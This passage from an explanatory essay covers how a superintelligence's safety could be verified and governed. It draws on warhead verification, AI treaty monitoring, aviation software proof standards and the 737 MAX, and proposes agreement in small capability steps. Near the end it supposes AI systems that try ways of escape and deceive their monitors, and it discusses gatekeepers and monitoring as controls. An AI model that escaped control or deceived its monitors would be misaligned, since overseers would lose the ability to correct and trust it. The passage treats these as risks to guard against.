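Arms control has the same problem. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a way to confirm that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning its design. The owner secretly preloads detectors with the exact complement of the pattern expected from a genuine warhead, then sends neutrons through the object into them. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends up with the same total, which reveals nothing about the design. But the test shows only that the object matches a reference warhead, so the inspector has to obtain a genuine reference, for example by taking one from a randomly chosen missile on active duty. For AI, inspectors would likewise have to choose which servers to check, instead of accepting a demonstration on servers the developer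 has prepared.

They would also have to look for undeclared servers, since a proof about one system can't show that no other exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches to monitoring large-scale AI. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower protection. Much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced a serious attack. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic. It finds that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many agreements without speculative advances, and some with existing hardware, though others would require major investment. An agreement about which models run in large data centres is among the easier ones to verify, but verification becomes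 harder if a superintelligence could run on hardware small enough to hide.

### How aviation regulators accept proofs

Regulators already accept formal proofs of safety-critical software. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls formal methods the "gold standard" of assurance. The main standard for civil aircraft software, DO-178C, sorts programs by how bad a failure would be and sets objectives for each class, with 71 for programs whose failure could cause a catastrophe. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, specifies when a manufacturer may meet some of these objectives with proofs instead of tests or reviews.

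The supplement's requirements are much the same as those an examiner of a superintelligence would set. The notation must have an exact mathematical meaning. The manufacturer must show that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false, and must state and justify every assumption. It must also show that any tool used for the checking is fit for the purpose, and it must still run some tests on the real computer. Airbus had already used proofs instead of some tests of individual software components for the A380, under the previous version of the standard.

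But DO-333 works because regulators have settled the other questions elsewhere. Engineers derive the software's requirements from a safety analysis of the whole aircraft. Regulators based the acceptable risk on the industry's record. At the time, large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failures and divided this risk of one in ten million among them, which gives one in a billion per flight hour for each. For a superintelligence, regulators would have no accident record to start from and no complete list of failures to divide the risk among.

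Even with shared standards, regulators can reach different conclusions. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty readings from a single sensor led the software to push the nose down repeatedly. As at Warsaw, the software did what its requirements called for. China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. After Boeing changed the design, American regulators let it fly again in November 2020 and European regulators in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. These regulators had been assessing each other's work for decades, and the aircraft was a modified version of one that had been flying since the 1960s.

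### Agreement in steps

Scientists might find it easier to agree on a series of smaller questions. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and go past each limit only with evidence of adequate safeguards. A proof would then not have to cover everything a superintelligence could do. A developer might prove that the next system can act only through a gatekeeper, and support the rest of the case with tests and monitoring.

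Each step would also produce evidence about the world model. If the model for one level of ability predicted which ways of escape the system would try and how its operators would react, then before considering the next level, scientists could compare these predictions with what happened. The results could give the second scientist in the earlier example, who suspected an important omission, good reason to raise or lower their confidence in the model. It would help to write the predictions down before each step, so that nobody could adjust the model afterwards and claim it had predicted correctly.

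The steps have to be small enough for the evidence from one to apply to the next. A system that cannot yet deceive its monitors provides little evidence about one that can. The suggested measure for setting the limits is how well a model predicts text, which may not show when the ability to deceive appears. The risks also add up. If scientists accept a 1% chance of catastrophe at each of ten steps, the total is about 9.6%, which few of them would accept in a single decision. To keep the total below 1%, they would have to limit each step to about 0.1%.
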